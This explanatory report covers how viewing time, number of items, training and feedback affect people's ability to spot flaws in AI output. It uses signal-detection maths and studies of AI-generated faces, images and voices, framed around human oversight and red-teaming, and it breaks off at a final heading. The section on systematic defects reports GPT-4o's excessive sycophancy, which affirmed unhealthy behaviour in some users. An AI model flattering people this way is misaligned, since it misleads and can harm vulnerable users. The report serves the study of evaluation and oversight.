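# How viewing time, repetition, training and feedback affect people's ability to spot flaws in AI output

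## Kinds of flaw, kinds of exposure, and how detection is measured

In human evaluation of AI output, people judge what an AI system produces, such as an answer, an image, a voice recording or a piece of code. These evaluators may be paid raters, professional testers, subject experts or ordinary users. Developers use their judgments to train systems, compare them and decide when one is ready for release. These uses all assume that evaluators notice flaws. How well they do this may depend on how long they look at each output, how many outputs they have seen, what training they have had, and whether anyone tells them when they are wrong.

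In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

Red-teaming, an AI safety activity that relies heavily on human judgment, is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly, whether by hand, with automated attacks, or both. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities, such attacks consistently elicit harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems. Finding nothing is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the worst behaviour testers uncover is only a lower bound on the worst the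 system can do.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of it. The first, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight in training. The second, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, in which a judge hears arguments for and against an answer. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), this may help a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct.

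### What evaluators look for

Signs of machine origin are features from which a person can tell that an AI system made an item, whether or not they do any harm. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sorted the signs they found in AI pictures of people into five groups:

- implausible anatomy, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck;
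- stylistic artifacts, such as waxy skin or a cinematic gloss;
- functional implausibilities, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket;
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions;
- sociocultural implausibilities, such as swimwear at a funeral.

In one study, visitors to the researchers' public website tried to tell 450 generated pictures from 149 real photographs. They were right about the generated pictures 76% of the time and about the photographs 74% of the time.

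Substantive errors are faults in the content, such as a wrong answer, a bug or a misread figure on an invoice, that would be faults no matter who or what made the item. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for instance, reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, also count unfair outputs as errors, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before evaluators can be scored on spotting breaches of it.

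A malformed hand and a wrong answer are single-item flaws, which an evaluator can in principle find by examining one output. Systematic defects recur across a system's outputs and may show only when someone compares many of them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. One flattering reply can seem merely polite, and the flattery looks like a property of the system only after many such replies to people who plainly deserved different answers. Unfairness, too, often shows only in a pattern, such as who gets rejected for loans, because any single rejection may be defensible.

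Most experiments on human detection test whether people can spot signs of machine origin. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made from human-made text, images or voices. Ramos also counted at least 16 publications on the subject in the first three months of 2026. Accuracy in the reviewed studies was mostly near chance, and only eight of 34 estimates were reliably above 50%. However, Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters rather than the number of judgments, so a small study of highly skilled raters could easily fail to meet that standard.

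Such results are at best a partial measure of how well people can supervise AI. Recognizing AI output and spotting its flaws overlap to some extent, since a sixth finger in a picture is both a sign of machine origin and a defect. But an item's origin and its quality are separate questions, and people's judgments of the two can diverge. Ramos found that evaluators of personal statements and academic manuscripts often thought the AI-written ones were human work and judged them to be better. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) examined both who had made a post and whether its content was real or fake. It found that participants were more receptive to human-made posts than to AI-generated ones, even when the human-made posts were fake. Someone who could identify machine origin perfectly, but relied on it to judge truth, would accept those fake posts.

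Skill at finding one sort of sign may not carry over to another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people classified faces and voices as real or synthetic. They got 65% of the faces right and 54% of the voices, and a person's skill with faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Voice scores were so close to guessing that there was little skill to predict, and the relationship only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Still, if it is unclear whether skill with faces carries over to voices, there is even less reason to assume it carries over to finding faults in code, which is a much less similar task.

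### Kinds of exposure

"More exposure" to AI output can mean at least six things, and findings about one don't necessarily apply to the others. Viewing time is how long an evaluator can look at, read or listen to a single output before judging it. The number of items is how many outputs the evaluator has judged or seen so far. Side-by-side comparison shows the evaluator two or more outputs at once. Instruction is teaching about what to look for, usually before the judging starts. Feedback is telling the evaluator, after a judgment, whether it was right. Past experience is what the evaluator has done before the study, such as years of daily chatbot use. Experimenters cannot assign it at random, so people who have a lot of it may differ from everyone else in other ways.

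A single experiment normally mixes several of these. Ivory and colleagues showed each participant 40 faces, one at a time, for 2.75 seconds each. Beforehand, participants had studied four labelled real faces and four labelled synthetic ones for as long as they liked, and had done three practice trials with feedback. They got no feedback during the main task. So the 65% is the accuracy of people with very little viewing time, a moderate number of items, a little instruction and a little feedback. If the researchers had told participants the right answer after each of the 40 faces, any improvement over the session could have come from the feedback, the repetition or both. They would have needed a second group that judged the same faces without feedback to tell which.

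When participants choose how many items to judge, the late judgments come only from people who stayed, and those people may well have been good at the task from the start. This makes it hard to compare late judgments with early ones. On the website that Kamali and colleagues ran, three quarters of visitors saw 16 or fewer images, while one person responded to 502. The researchers therefore compared individuals on their first ten images only, using the 15,205 people who had seen at least ten.

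### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The share of flawed items an evaluator catches has to be read alongside its accuracy on sound ones, because an evaluator that flags everything will catch every flaw. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared AI models with people at sorting AI portraits from real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI portraits, compared with 84.7% for the human observers. But it called almost everything AI, so it was right about only 31.8% of the real photographs, compared with 85.7% for people.

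A hit is a flawed item that the evaluator flags, a miss is a flawed item that the evaluator passes, and a false alarm is a sound item that the evaluator flags. (In studies of machine origin, "flawed" means AI-made.) The hit rate is the share of flawed items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. These two rates fully describe performance on such a test, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

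Psychologists turn the two rates into more useful quantities with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception. In the standard version, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, lay it out, every item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind, here an impression that something is wrong. Flawed items produce more of it on average, but the amount varies, and some sound items look worse than some flawed ones. The evaluator sets a criterion, a level of evidence above which the verdict is "flawed". Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from flawed items and the average from sound items, in standard deviations. The measure of the criterion, c, is how far the evaluator's cut-off lies from the neutral point midway between those averages. The formulas are

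d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell flawed from sound. A negative c means a readiness to say "flawed", and a positive c means reluctance.

Measured d′ values tend to be modest. Participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), who judged 18 videos each, averaged a d′ of 0.66 with almost no bias and were right 62% of the time. Ivory and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about −1.1. The human observers in the same comparison missed more of the AI portraits than Claude did but were much better judges overall, with a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of almost exactly zero.

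Percent correct cannot replace d′ because it mixes sensitivity with the criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, scoring 84% correct. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, scoring 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they separate old from new equally well, but the second is more willing to say "old".

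For example, evaluators might flag 50% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones before a training course, and 70% of flawed items and 40% of sound ones after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Percent correct (half the items flawed) | 65% | 65% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.14 |

Sensitivity did not rise after the course (the small drop is not worth interpreting). Only the criterion changed, which means the evaluators called more items flawed but got no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. A test made up only of flawed items would have missed this and shown a gain of 20 percentage points. The shift may still be useful where a miss would do serious harm, but among 1,000 items of which 100 are flawed, it adds 180 false alarms along with 20 hits. Training can also improve sensitivity. In *Generative AI Literacy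 Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant shift in c.

Comparing these figures across studies requires care. Ivory and colleagues treat the human items as the signal, so their c of −0.24 for faces indicates a bias towards answering "real". If synthetic faces were the signal, c would be +0.24 and d′ would stay the same. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z, so researchers have to adjust such rates slightly before calculating d′ or c. This adjustment matters most when each person judges only a few items. d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from flawed and from sound items follows normal curves of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly doubtful, and researchers cannot test it with yes-or-no verdicts alone.

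### Single items and pairs

In a single-item design, the evaluator sees one output and says whether it is flawed. In a paired-choice design, the evaluator sees two outputs, knows that exactly one is flawed, and picks it. Accuracy in the two designs is not directly comparable. With single items and a neutral criterion, the cut-off lies d′/2 from each average, so the expected accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. With pairs, the evaluator compares two impressions whose difference averages d′. That difference includes the noise of both items, so its standard deviation is √2 and the expected accuracy is Φ(d′/√2).

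An evaluator with a d′ of 1 should therefore get about 69% of single items right and 76% of pairs. Conversely, a score of 70% implies a d′ of about 1.05 if it comes from single items but only about 0.74 if it comes from pairs. A study that reports 76% with pairs and one that reports 69% with single items have thus found equally good evaluators. A study would show that comparison improves detection only if paired accuracy were higher than the same people's single-item d′ predicts.

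In paired choice, general suspicion cannot inflate the score because the evaluator must pick exactly one item. For the same reason, paired choice cannot measure how suspicious people are. Someone who would have accepted both outputs in ordinary use still has to choose, and will often choose correctly. Researchers sometimes report a c for paired designs, but with a different meaning. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a Turing test study in which interrogators tried to tell human from AI responses, c is the tendency to favour one of the two intervals regardless of its content.

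## What theory predicts about longer viewing and more samples

An evaluator's d′ depends on how much evidence the evaluator can gather before answering, so it should rise with viewing time. Psychologists who studied faint sounds and memory worked out how fast it should rise and when it should stop rising. The number of outputs also matters, because evaluators can't notice a rare flaw unless they come across it. The mathematics for this comes largely from medicine, where statisticians asked how much risk could remain after a run of patients without complications.

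### Viewing time and the square root

Suppose that viewing an output consists of many short looks, each giving a separate impression of how wrong the output seems, and that one look alone would give a sensitivity of d′. After n looks the evaluator adds the impressions up. The gap between flawed and sound outputs is now n times as large. The chance variation has grown only by a factor of √n, because misleading impressions in one direction partly cancel those in the other. Sensitivity is the gap divided by the variation:

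d′ after n looks = n d′ / √n = d′√n

Doubling d′ therefore takes four times as much viewing time. An evaluator with a d′ of 0.5 after five seconds would judge about 60% of single items correctly. The same evaluator should reach a d′ of 1 (69% correct) after 20 seconds and a d′ of 2 (84%) after 80 seconds.

David Green and John Swets derived this prediction in their 1966 book on signal detection, and Swets and Birdsall (1967), in *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, tested it on six high-school students who listened for a faint tone in noise. Each trial had six listening intervals, with the tone present in all of them or in none, and the students updated their judgment after each interval. Three students had trained by answering yes or no, and their average d′ rose from 1.19 after one interval to 2.34 after six, somewhat more slowly than the square root of the number of intervals.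 The other three had trained by rating how likely a tone was on a four-point scale, and their average d′ rose from 1.07 to 2.92, at least as fast as predicted. Swets and Birdsall thought yes-or-no training had taught students to reduce each interval to a verdict and discard the rest of what they had heard. Each group had only three students, but Swets and Birdsall found the same difference when they repeated the experiment.

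People could combine looks in a cruder way, by flagging an item as soon as any look seems wrong. This catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. With a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 16% per look, six looks give 99% hits and 65% false alarms. The resulting d′ is 2.1, compared with 2.9 from adding up the impressions. The yes-or-no listeners did not do this, since their false-alarm rates fell or stayed level as the intervals went by.

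### Why the gains level off

The square-root prediction holds only if the noise in each look is independent, and often it isn't. For example, a photograph of a real but unusual hand looks suspicious on both the first glance and the tenth. Averaging those looks doesn't remove the error, because it comes from the picture itself.

In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, Swets, Shipley and colleagues separated background noise from noise inside the listener by repeating a tone with either new background noise each time or exactly the same noise. With new noise, d′ grew as the square root of the number of repetitions. Using the identical noise, they estimated that about half of the variation arose inside the listener. If only that half changes from look to look, any two looks have a correlation of about 0.5.

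Correlation between looks, written ρ, puts a ceiling on sensitivity. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a formula for the best possible performance of a team whose members' judgments are correlated. When all members are equally able it reduces to

d′ after n looks = d′√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

and the same algebra holds for n looks by one person. The gap between flawed and sound items still grows n-fold, but the shared part of the noise now grows just as fast. With ρ = 0 the formula gives back the square root. With any positive ρ, sensitivity can approach d′/√ρ but never pass it. For an evaluator whose d′ is 1 after one look, it gives:

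| Looks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| No limit | No ceiling | 2.24 | 1.41 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of looks provides only as much information as two independent looks. People may not allow for this. In Sorkin's experiments, participants gave slightly too much weight to sources that agreed with one another, even when those sources were no more informative than less consistent ones. An evaluator who gets the same impression ten times may likewise feel surer than the evidence warrants.

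Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, reached the same curve from a model of how people decide whether an item was on a list they had studied. In the model, a person keeps a running tally that goes up when a feature of the item matches memory and down when it does not, and answers when the tally hits an upper or a lower boundary. The average speed at which the tally moves is the drift. It differs between items because people remember some better than others. Carried over to flaw detection, let u be the average drift for flawed outputs and v the average for sound ones, let η be the standard deviation of drift between outputs of the same kind, and let s² be the moment-to-moment noise that builds up per second. After t seconds the average gap is (u − v)t and the variance is η²t² + s²t, so

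d′ after t seconds = (u − v) / √(η² + s²/t)

At first the s²/t term dominates, and d′ grows roughly as the square root of time. As viewing continues, that term shrinks and d′ levels off at (u − v)/η. Variation between items acts like correlated noise, because an output that looks better than it is looks that way in every second of viewing. Ratcliff points out that without this variation, d′ would grow without limit.

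With the values Ratcliff used, d′ reaches 71% of its ceiling after 0.2 seconds of comparison and 91% after one second. That curve closely fitted data from an experiment by Adam Reed in which people had to respond at a signal, saying whether a letter was one they had just seen. Checking a page of code takes far longer than recognizing a letter, so evaluators can expect a curve of similar shape over a longer timescale.

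The model also explains why the viewing times people choose are poor evidence of whether looking longer helps. Unclear items have a drift near zero, so they take longer to reach a boundary and produce more errors. The longest viewing times may therefore accompany the least accurate judgments, even if every extra second improved accuracy. A fair test has to measure accuracy at viewing times that the experimenter sets.

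### When more looking adds nothing

Suppose an AI-written legal summary attributes a ruling to the wrong court. An evaluator who knows the case may see the error at once. To an evaluator who doesn't, the sentence looks exactly like a correct one, so u equals v and the numerator in Ratcliff's formula is zero. More viewing time reduces noise, but d′ stays at zero however long the evaluator looks.

Extra time can still help if the evaluator spends it looking up the ruling, because this new source of evidence makes u and v differ where they did not before. Time limits on evaluators may therefore matter in two ways. They leave less time to inspect what is on the screen, and they prevent the search, calculation or test run that would have supplied the missing fact. An experiment that lengthens viewing time but forbids outside help measures only the first effect.

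A false belief harms an evaluator's judgment more than a gap in knowledge does. An evaluator who wrongly thinks another court made the ruling will see correct summaries as wrong and incorrect ones as right. The drift is then toward the wrong answer, so longer viewing makes a mistake more likely, much as majority votes can make errors worse when most voters share a misconception.

### The chance of catching a rare flaw

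Let p be the share of outputs that contain a certain flaw, and h the evaluator's hit rate for that flaw at a given viewing time. Each output then leads to a catch with probability ph. The chance that n outputs in a row all fail to produce one is (1 − ph)^n, so

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − ph)^n

If a flaw affects 1% of outputs, an evaluator who always notices it has a 63% chance of catching it in 100 outputs, and one who notices it half the time has a 39% chance. For a 95% chance, the first evaluator needs 299 outputs and the second needs 598. More outputs can therefore make up for a lower chance of noticing the flaw in each affected output (h), as long as h is above zero.

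This holds only if the misses are independent. Suppose h is 0.5 because half of all evaluators know the relevant fact and always spot the flaw, while the other half never do. A randomly chosen evaluator who sees 598 outputs then has about a 50% chance of catching it, rather than 95%. Giving that person more outputs barely helps, but adding a second evaluator helps a lot. We can tell whether misses are independent from repeated judgments by the same people, but not from an average hit rate.

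Evaluators often find no instance of a flaw and want to know how common it could still be. The usual answer is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. If an event doesn't occur in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) retraces the derivation. If an event has probability r, the chance of not seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the exact limit. The 3 in the rule is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The approximation is very close for n above about 30, and even at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact figure is 14%.

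The upper limit is often uncomfortably high. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The upper limit for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old risk. Bringing it down to 0.15% would take 2,000 patients without a reaction. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true rate was 0.4% for one series and 12% for another.

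The rule assumes that every event is seen, which is reasonable for deaths on the operating table but much less so for errors in AI output. Finding no flaws in n outputs only limits ph, the rate of *noticed* flaws, so the limit on the flaw rate itself is 3/(nh). After 300 outputs with no flaw found, that limit is 1% for a perfect evaluator but 5% for one who notices a fifth of the flaws. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, advises them to check how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report gives zero events. For AI output, developers could estimate h by mixing in items with planted flaws, provided these are about as hard to see as the real ones.

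Another objection is to using 3/n as an estimate of the risk, when it is only an upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should combine the clean record with what they already know. For the contrast agent, they started from the old agent's risk and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule's limit.

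Their other example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "cautious" limit of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The cautious limit made the disorder look less likely because it assumed more false positives.

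Winkler and colleagues are right that a limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. But their alternative depends on relevant experience, and a developer who assumes that a new model resembles the last one may be assuming what the evaluation is meant to check. For such an evaluation, 3/(nh) is the safer figure to report, as long as readers treat it as a limit.

### Dividing a fixed hour

When total viewing time is fixed, viewing each output for longer raises h and lowers n. In an invented example, an evaluator has one hour, the flaw affects 1% of outputs, and h is 0.2 after 10 seconds, 0.6 after 60 and 0.8 after 180.

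| Time per output | Outputs in an hour | h | At least one catch | At least two catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.2 | 51% | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 0.6 | 30% | 5% |
| 180 seconds | 20 | 0.8 | 15% | 1% |
| 10 seconds, flaw almost invisible | 360 | 0.01 | 4% | under 0.1% |

Skimming gives a clearly higher chance of a catch in the first three rows, although the skimmer misses four out of five flaws. When ph is small, that chance depends almost entirely on h divided by the time per output, which is 0.02 per second for skimming, 0.01 at 60 seconds and 0.004 at 180. The ratio does not include the flaw rate, so on this model a flaw's rarity is no reason to look longer at each output, but a flaw being hard to see may be. If h at 10 seconds drops to 0.01 and the other values stay the same, the skimmer's chance of a catch falls to about 4% and a minute per output becomes the best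 of the three choices.

Time spent on each output before inspection begins can remove the advantage of skimming. If opening an output and reading its prompt takes 20 seconds, the hour holds only 120 skimmed outputs or 45 that get a full minute of inspection. The chances are then 21% for skimming and 24% for the longer inspection.

Some outputs need less time than others. Swets and colleagues found that listeners who could stop as soon as they were sure made no more errors than listeners given a fixed number of repetitions, and needed 30% fewer repetitions. An evaluator could likewise stop early on clear cases and use the time saved for unclear ones or for more outputs. However, the listeners knew what tone to listen for, and an evaluator who does not know what form a flaw will take has less basis for deciding when to stop.

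The table leaves out false alarms, which makes skimming look better than it is. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the skimmer would wrongly flag about 18 sound outputs in the hour while catching 0.7 flawed ones on average. The evaluator who spends 180 seconds per output would raise one false alarm in the same time. If each flag takes three minutes to check, the skimmer's flags would create almost another hour of work. By the formula alone, flagging outputs at random would even rank ahead of reading them, because it catches some flaws and takes no time.

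To recognise a pattern, an evaluator also has to notice at least two instances of the flaw and connect them. Even the skimmer notices two or more only 16% of the time. With a systematic defect such as flattery, h may be close to zero at any viewing time.

For defects like these, the square-root argument is the better guide, because each output gives weak evidence about the whole system. If a single reply separates a flattering system from a sound one with a d′ of only 0.2, then 100 independent replies would in theory give a d′ of 2. To reach that, the evaluator must keep track of faint suspicions from one reply to the next, or record ratings that someone can add up later. If the evaluator just marks each reply "acceptable", that evidence is lost. The replies also need to come from varied prompts, because similar prompts give correlated evidence, and a correlation of just 0.05 would limit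 d′ to about 0.8 after the same 100 replies.

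## Experiments that vary how long people look or listen

If sensitivity rises with viewing time and then levels off, showing people similar outputs for different lengths of time should reveal that pattern. Few studies have done this with AI output, and most of them tested whether people can spot signs that a picture or voice was machine-made.

### Thresholds in milliseconds

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) used viewing time to measure the quality of the leading image generators of the time, reasoning that people need longer to spot fakes made by a better generator. Paid evaluators saw one image at a time, half of them real. Each image was immediately followed by four distorted images, shown for 30 milliseconds each, to stop evaluators from working on an afterimage. Evaluators then answered "real" or "fake" and learned whether they were right.

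Zhou and colleagues set the display time with an adaptive staircase, in which right answers shorten the next display and wrong answers lengthen it. The display time started at 500 milliseconds and could move between 100 and 1,000. It drifts towards the point where the evaluator can only just do the task, and the step sizes determine the accuracy at that point. If a wrong answer adds three times as much time as a right answer removes, the staircase settles where right answers are three times as common as wrong ones, which is the 75% accuracy Zhou and colleagues were aiming for. (Their paper gives the steps the other way round, as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, which would balance at 25% if every answer moved the display time.) Each evaluator did three runs of 150 images, and the score was the most frequent display time in each run, averaged over the three.

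On small pictures of celebrities' faces, the best generator, StyleGAN, scored 439 milliseconds. The next best, ProGAN, scored 364 milliseconds, and two weaker generators scored near the minimum of 100.

The 439-millisecond score for StyleGAN faces doesn't show that people need that long to recognise one. A separate group judged the same generator's faces with no time limit and got 50.7% of the images wrong, and people who are still guessing with unlimited time would not reach the 75% threshold at any display time. The timed group may have become better at the task because it judged 450 images with feedback, while the untimed group judged 100. If so, the score reflects practice as well as time. The two methods ranked the generators in the same order, so the times can be used to rank generators even if they don't measure how long people need. The untimed version also cost about $60 per generator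 instead of $360, and Zhou and colleagues used only that version when they moved on from faces to objects.

Even a valid threshold is only one point on the curve of accuracy against time, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an evaluator would gain from another second or another ten.

### From one second to unlimited time

The best evidence on viewing time comes from a website where Kamali and colleagues asked visitors to tell generated pictures of people from real photographs. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers about 599 images. Starting with each visitor's sixth image, the site randomly chose how long to show each image: 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no limit. A message told the visitor about any limit, and the visitor pressed a button to reveal the image and start the countdown.

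With one second to look, visitors correctly identified 72% of the generated images and 72% of the real photographs. With five seconds, both figures rose to 77%. Accuracy on real photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on generated images reached 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20. Removing the time limit brought no further gain. Extra time probably helps more with generated images because a visitor may find a flaw that shows the image is generated, while real photographs rarely contain anything that proves them real.

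Extra time helped far more on some images than it did on average. Accuracy on one generated picture rose from 27% at one second to 70% at 20 seconds, and on another from 44% to 82%. The share of generated images that people identified no better than chance fell from 43% at one second to 30% at five, 25% at 10 and 17% at 20, and stayed at 17% with no time limit. Kamali and colleagues describe these images in one place as below chance and in another as consistent with random guessing. The second description fits better, since average accuracy could hardly have been 72% if people had mostly answered wrongly on 43% of the images.

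The benefit of time also depended on the type of flaw. The researchers labelled the flaws in the 218 harder images, those with accuracy below 80%. At one second, visitors were right about 59% of the images with anatomical flaws, 60% of those with stylistic flaws and 55% of those with functional flaws. Unlimited time added 11 percentage points for anatomical and stylistic flaws and 18 for functional ones, which closed the gap. One picture with functional flaws showed a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings and a shirt whose pattern broke up into glitches. Such flaws often lie away from the main subject, and people must know how the object should look to notice them.

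Visitors seem to have looked for other flaws before functional ones. They mentioned anatomy in 61% of their comments on why an image looked AI-generated and functional flaws in 21%, although functional flaws were slightly more common in the labelled images. This comparison is rough because the comments also covered easier images and GPT-3.5 sorted the comments into themes. Of all these flaws, functional ones are most like errors in an answer or a program, because people can spot either only if they know how the thing should work. The extra gain for functional flaws is therefore a reason to expect time to matter at least as much for answers and programs, but this would still need to be tested.

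Kamali and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. They generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they generated 482 new images from the prompts behind 39 of the chosen ones and used them all. The hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones from the same prompts. The researchers also excluded from their analysis every image that people got right more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 generated images and four real ones. Looking for 20 seconds can't help people with an image that is obvious in one, so both choices probably make extra time look more valuable than it would be for a generator's ordinary output.

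The site also told visitors the right answer after every image, so the results describe people who were learning as they went. At the start, visitors called 63% of images fake, but this tendency weakened after a few images. Some of it may have been justified, because until May 2024 the site did not balance real and generated images, and its collection held three times as many generated ones. The early tendency should have had little effect on the comparison between display times, since timed display began with the sixth image. It is still unknown whether people who get no feedback would gain as much from extra time.

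### Why the gain falls short of the square root

A score of 72% on both kinds of image corresponds to a d′ of about 1.17. If five seconds gave visitors five independent one-second looks, the square-root rule would raise d′ to 2.6, or about 90% correct. Visitors scored 77%, a d′ of only 1.48. The table compares the results with the square-root prediction and with the formula for correlated looks, counting each second as one look. It assumes that accuracy on real photographs stayed at 77% after five seconds.

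| Display time | Generated images | Real photographs | Average | Square-root rule | Correlated looks (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 78.5% | 97% | 78% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 79.5% | over 99% | 79% |

The formula for correlated looks comes within a point of every average. This close fit is limited evidence for the formula, because 0.5 was chosen to fit these results and treating a second as one look is arbitrary. Still, the curve has the shape the theory predicts when much of the noise comes from the picture.

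Excluding the easy images, those above 90% accuracy, made an average of 90% almost impossible, but this can explain only a small part of the shortfall. Even if visitors had identified all 68 excluded generated images correctly, their accuracy on generated images at five seconds would have been only about 80%.

Another likely reason is that the first few seconds were more useful than the later ones. People take in a lot at first glance and then check details, many of which turn out to be fine. Visitors may also have stopped looking early. Someone who decided after four seconds of a 20-second display gained nothing from the other 16. The experiment therefore measured the effect of *allowing* people more time, which is the relevant effect for a developer choosing a time limit for paid evaluators.

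### Listening again and listening longer

Research on speech seems to contradict these results. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) asked 529 speakers of English or Mandarin to identify computer-generated speech. Some heard 20 clips one at a time, and others heard 20 pairs in which a real and a synthetic voice spoke the same sentence. Participants could replay clips freely and received no feedback. Those who replayed a clip more often were no more accurate on it (correlation −0.05), and those who spent longer on the whole task were only slightly more accurate (0.10). Mai and colleagues concluded that spending more time does not seem to help.

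Neither correlation is strong evidence for that. Listeners chose which clips to replay, and they probably replayed the ones they found hardest. The total time also included rating their confidence and writing reasons for each answer, so people who typed slowly would seem to have listened for longer.

Clip length is a better test, because listeners did not choose it. Clips lasted between two and 11 seconds, and each additional second raised confidence-weighted accuracy by 0.8 points. Mai and colleagues call this negligible, but over the full nine-second range it adds up to about seven points, nearly twice the gain from hearing five labelled fakes beforehand. The effect was clear for pairs, at 1.2 points per second. For single clips it was 0.4 points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 1.1, so that result is inconclusive.

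Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a much wider range of lengths, from about 1 to 53 seconds. Their 300 listeners heard real voices and commercial clones of 220 speakers, and correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. Accuracy was higher on longer clips, but these tended to be spontaneous speech, which was itself easier to judge, while the shorter ones tended to be scripted sentences. Barrington and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and spontaneity in a follow-up with 25 new clips and 30 new listeners, but the two were still too closely linked.

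In theory, longer clips might help when replays don't because they contain new speech, with more places where a voice clone might stress a word oddly or pause at the wrong time. A replay presents the same sounds, so it can reduce only the random variation in how the listener perceives them. A second sentence may therefore be more useful to evaluators of AI voices than a replay of the first.

Comparing two clips helped far more than either. Listeners in Mai and colleagues' experiment were right about 70% of single clips and 86% of pairs. Choosing between two clips is an easier test, but the listeners' sensitivity (d′) of about 1.07 on single clips predicts only 78% for pairs. Both voices in a pair spoke the same sentence, so anything odd about the sentence affected both and cancelled out. Part of the unexplained gain may be a statistical artefact, because pooling answers from listeners with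 different thresholds for calling a clip fake makes their d′ look lower than it is. Mai and colleagues also note that someone who receives a suspicious call will rarely have a genuine recording of the same words.

### Time that people choose for themselves

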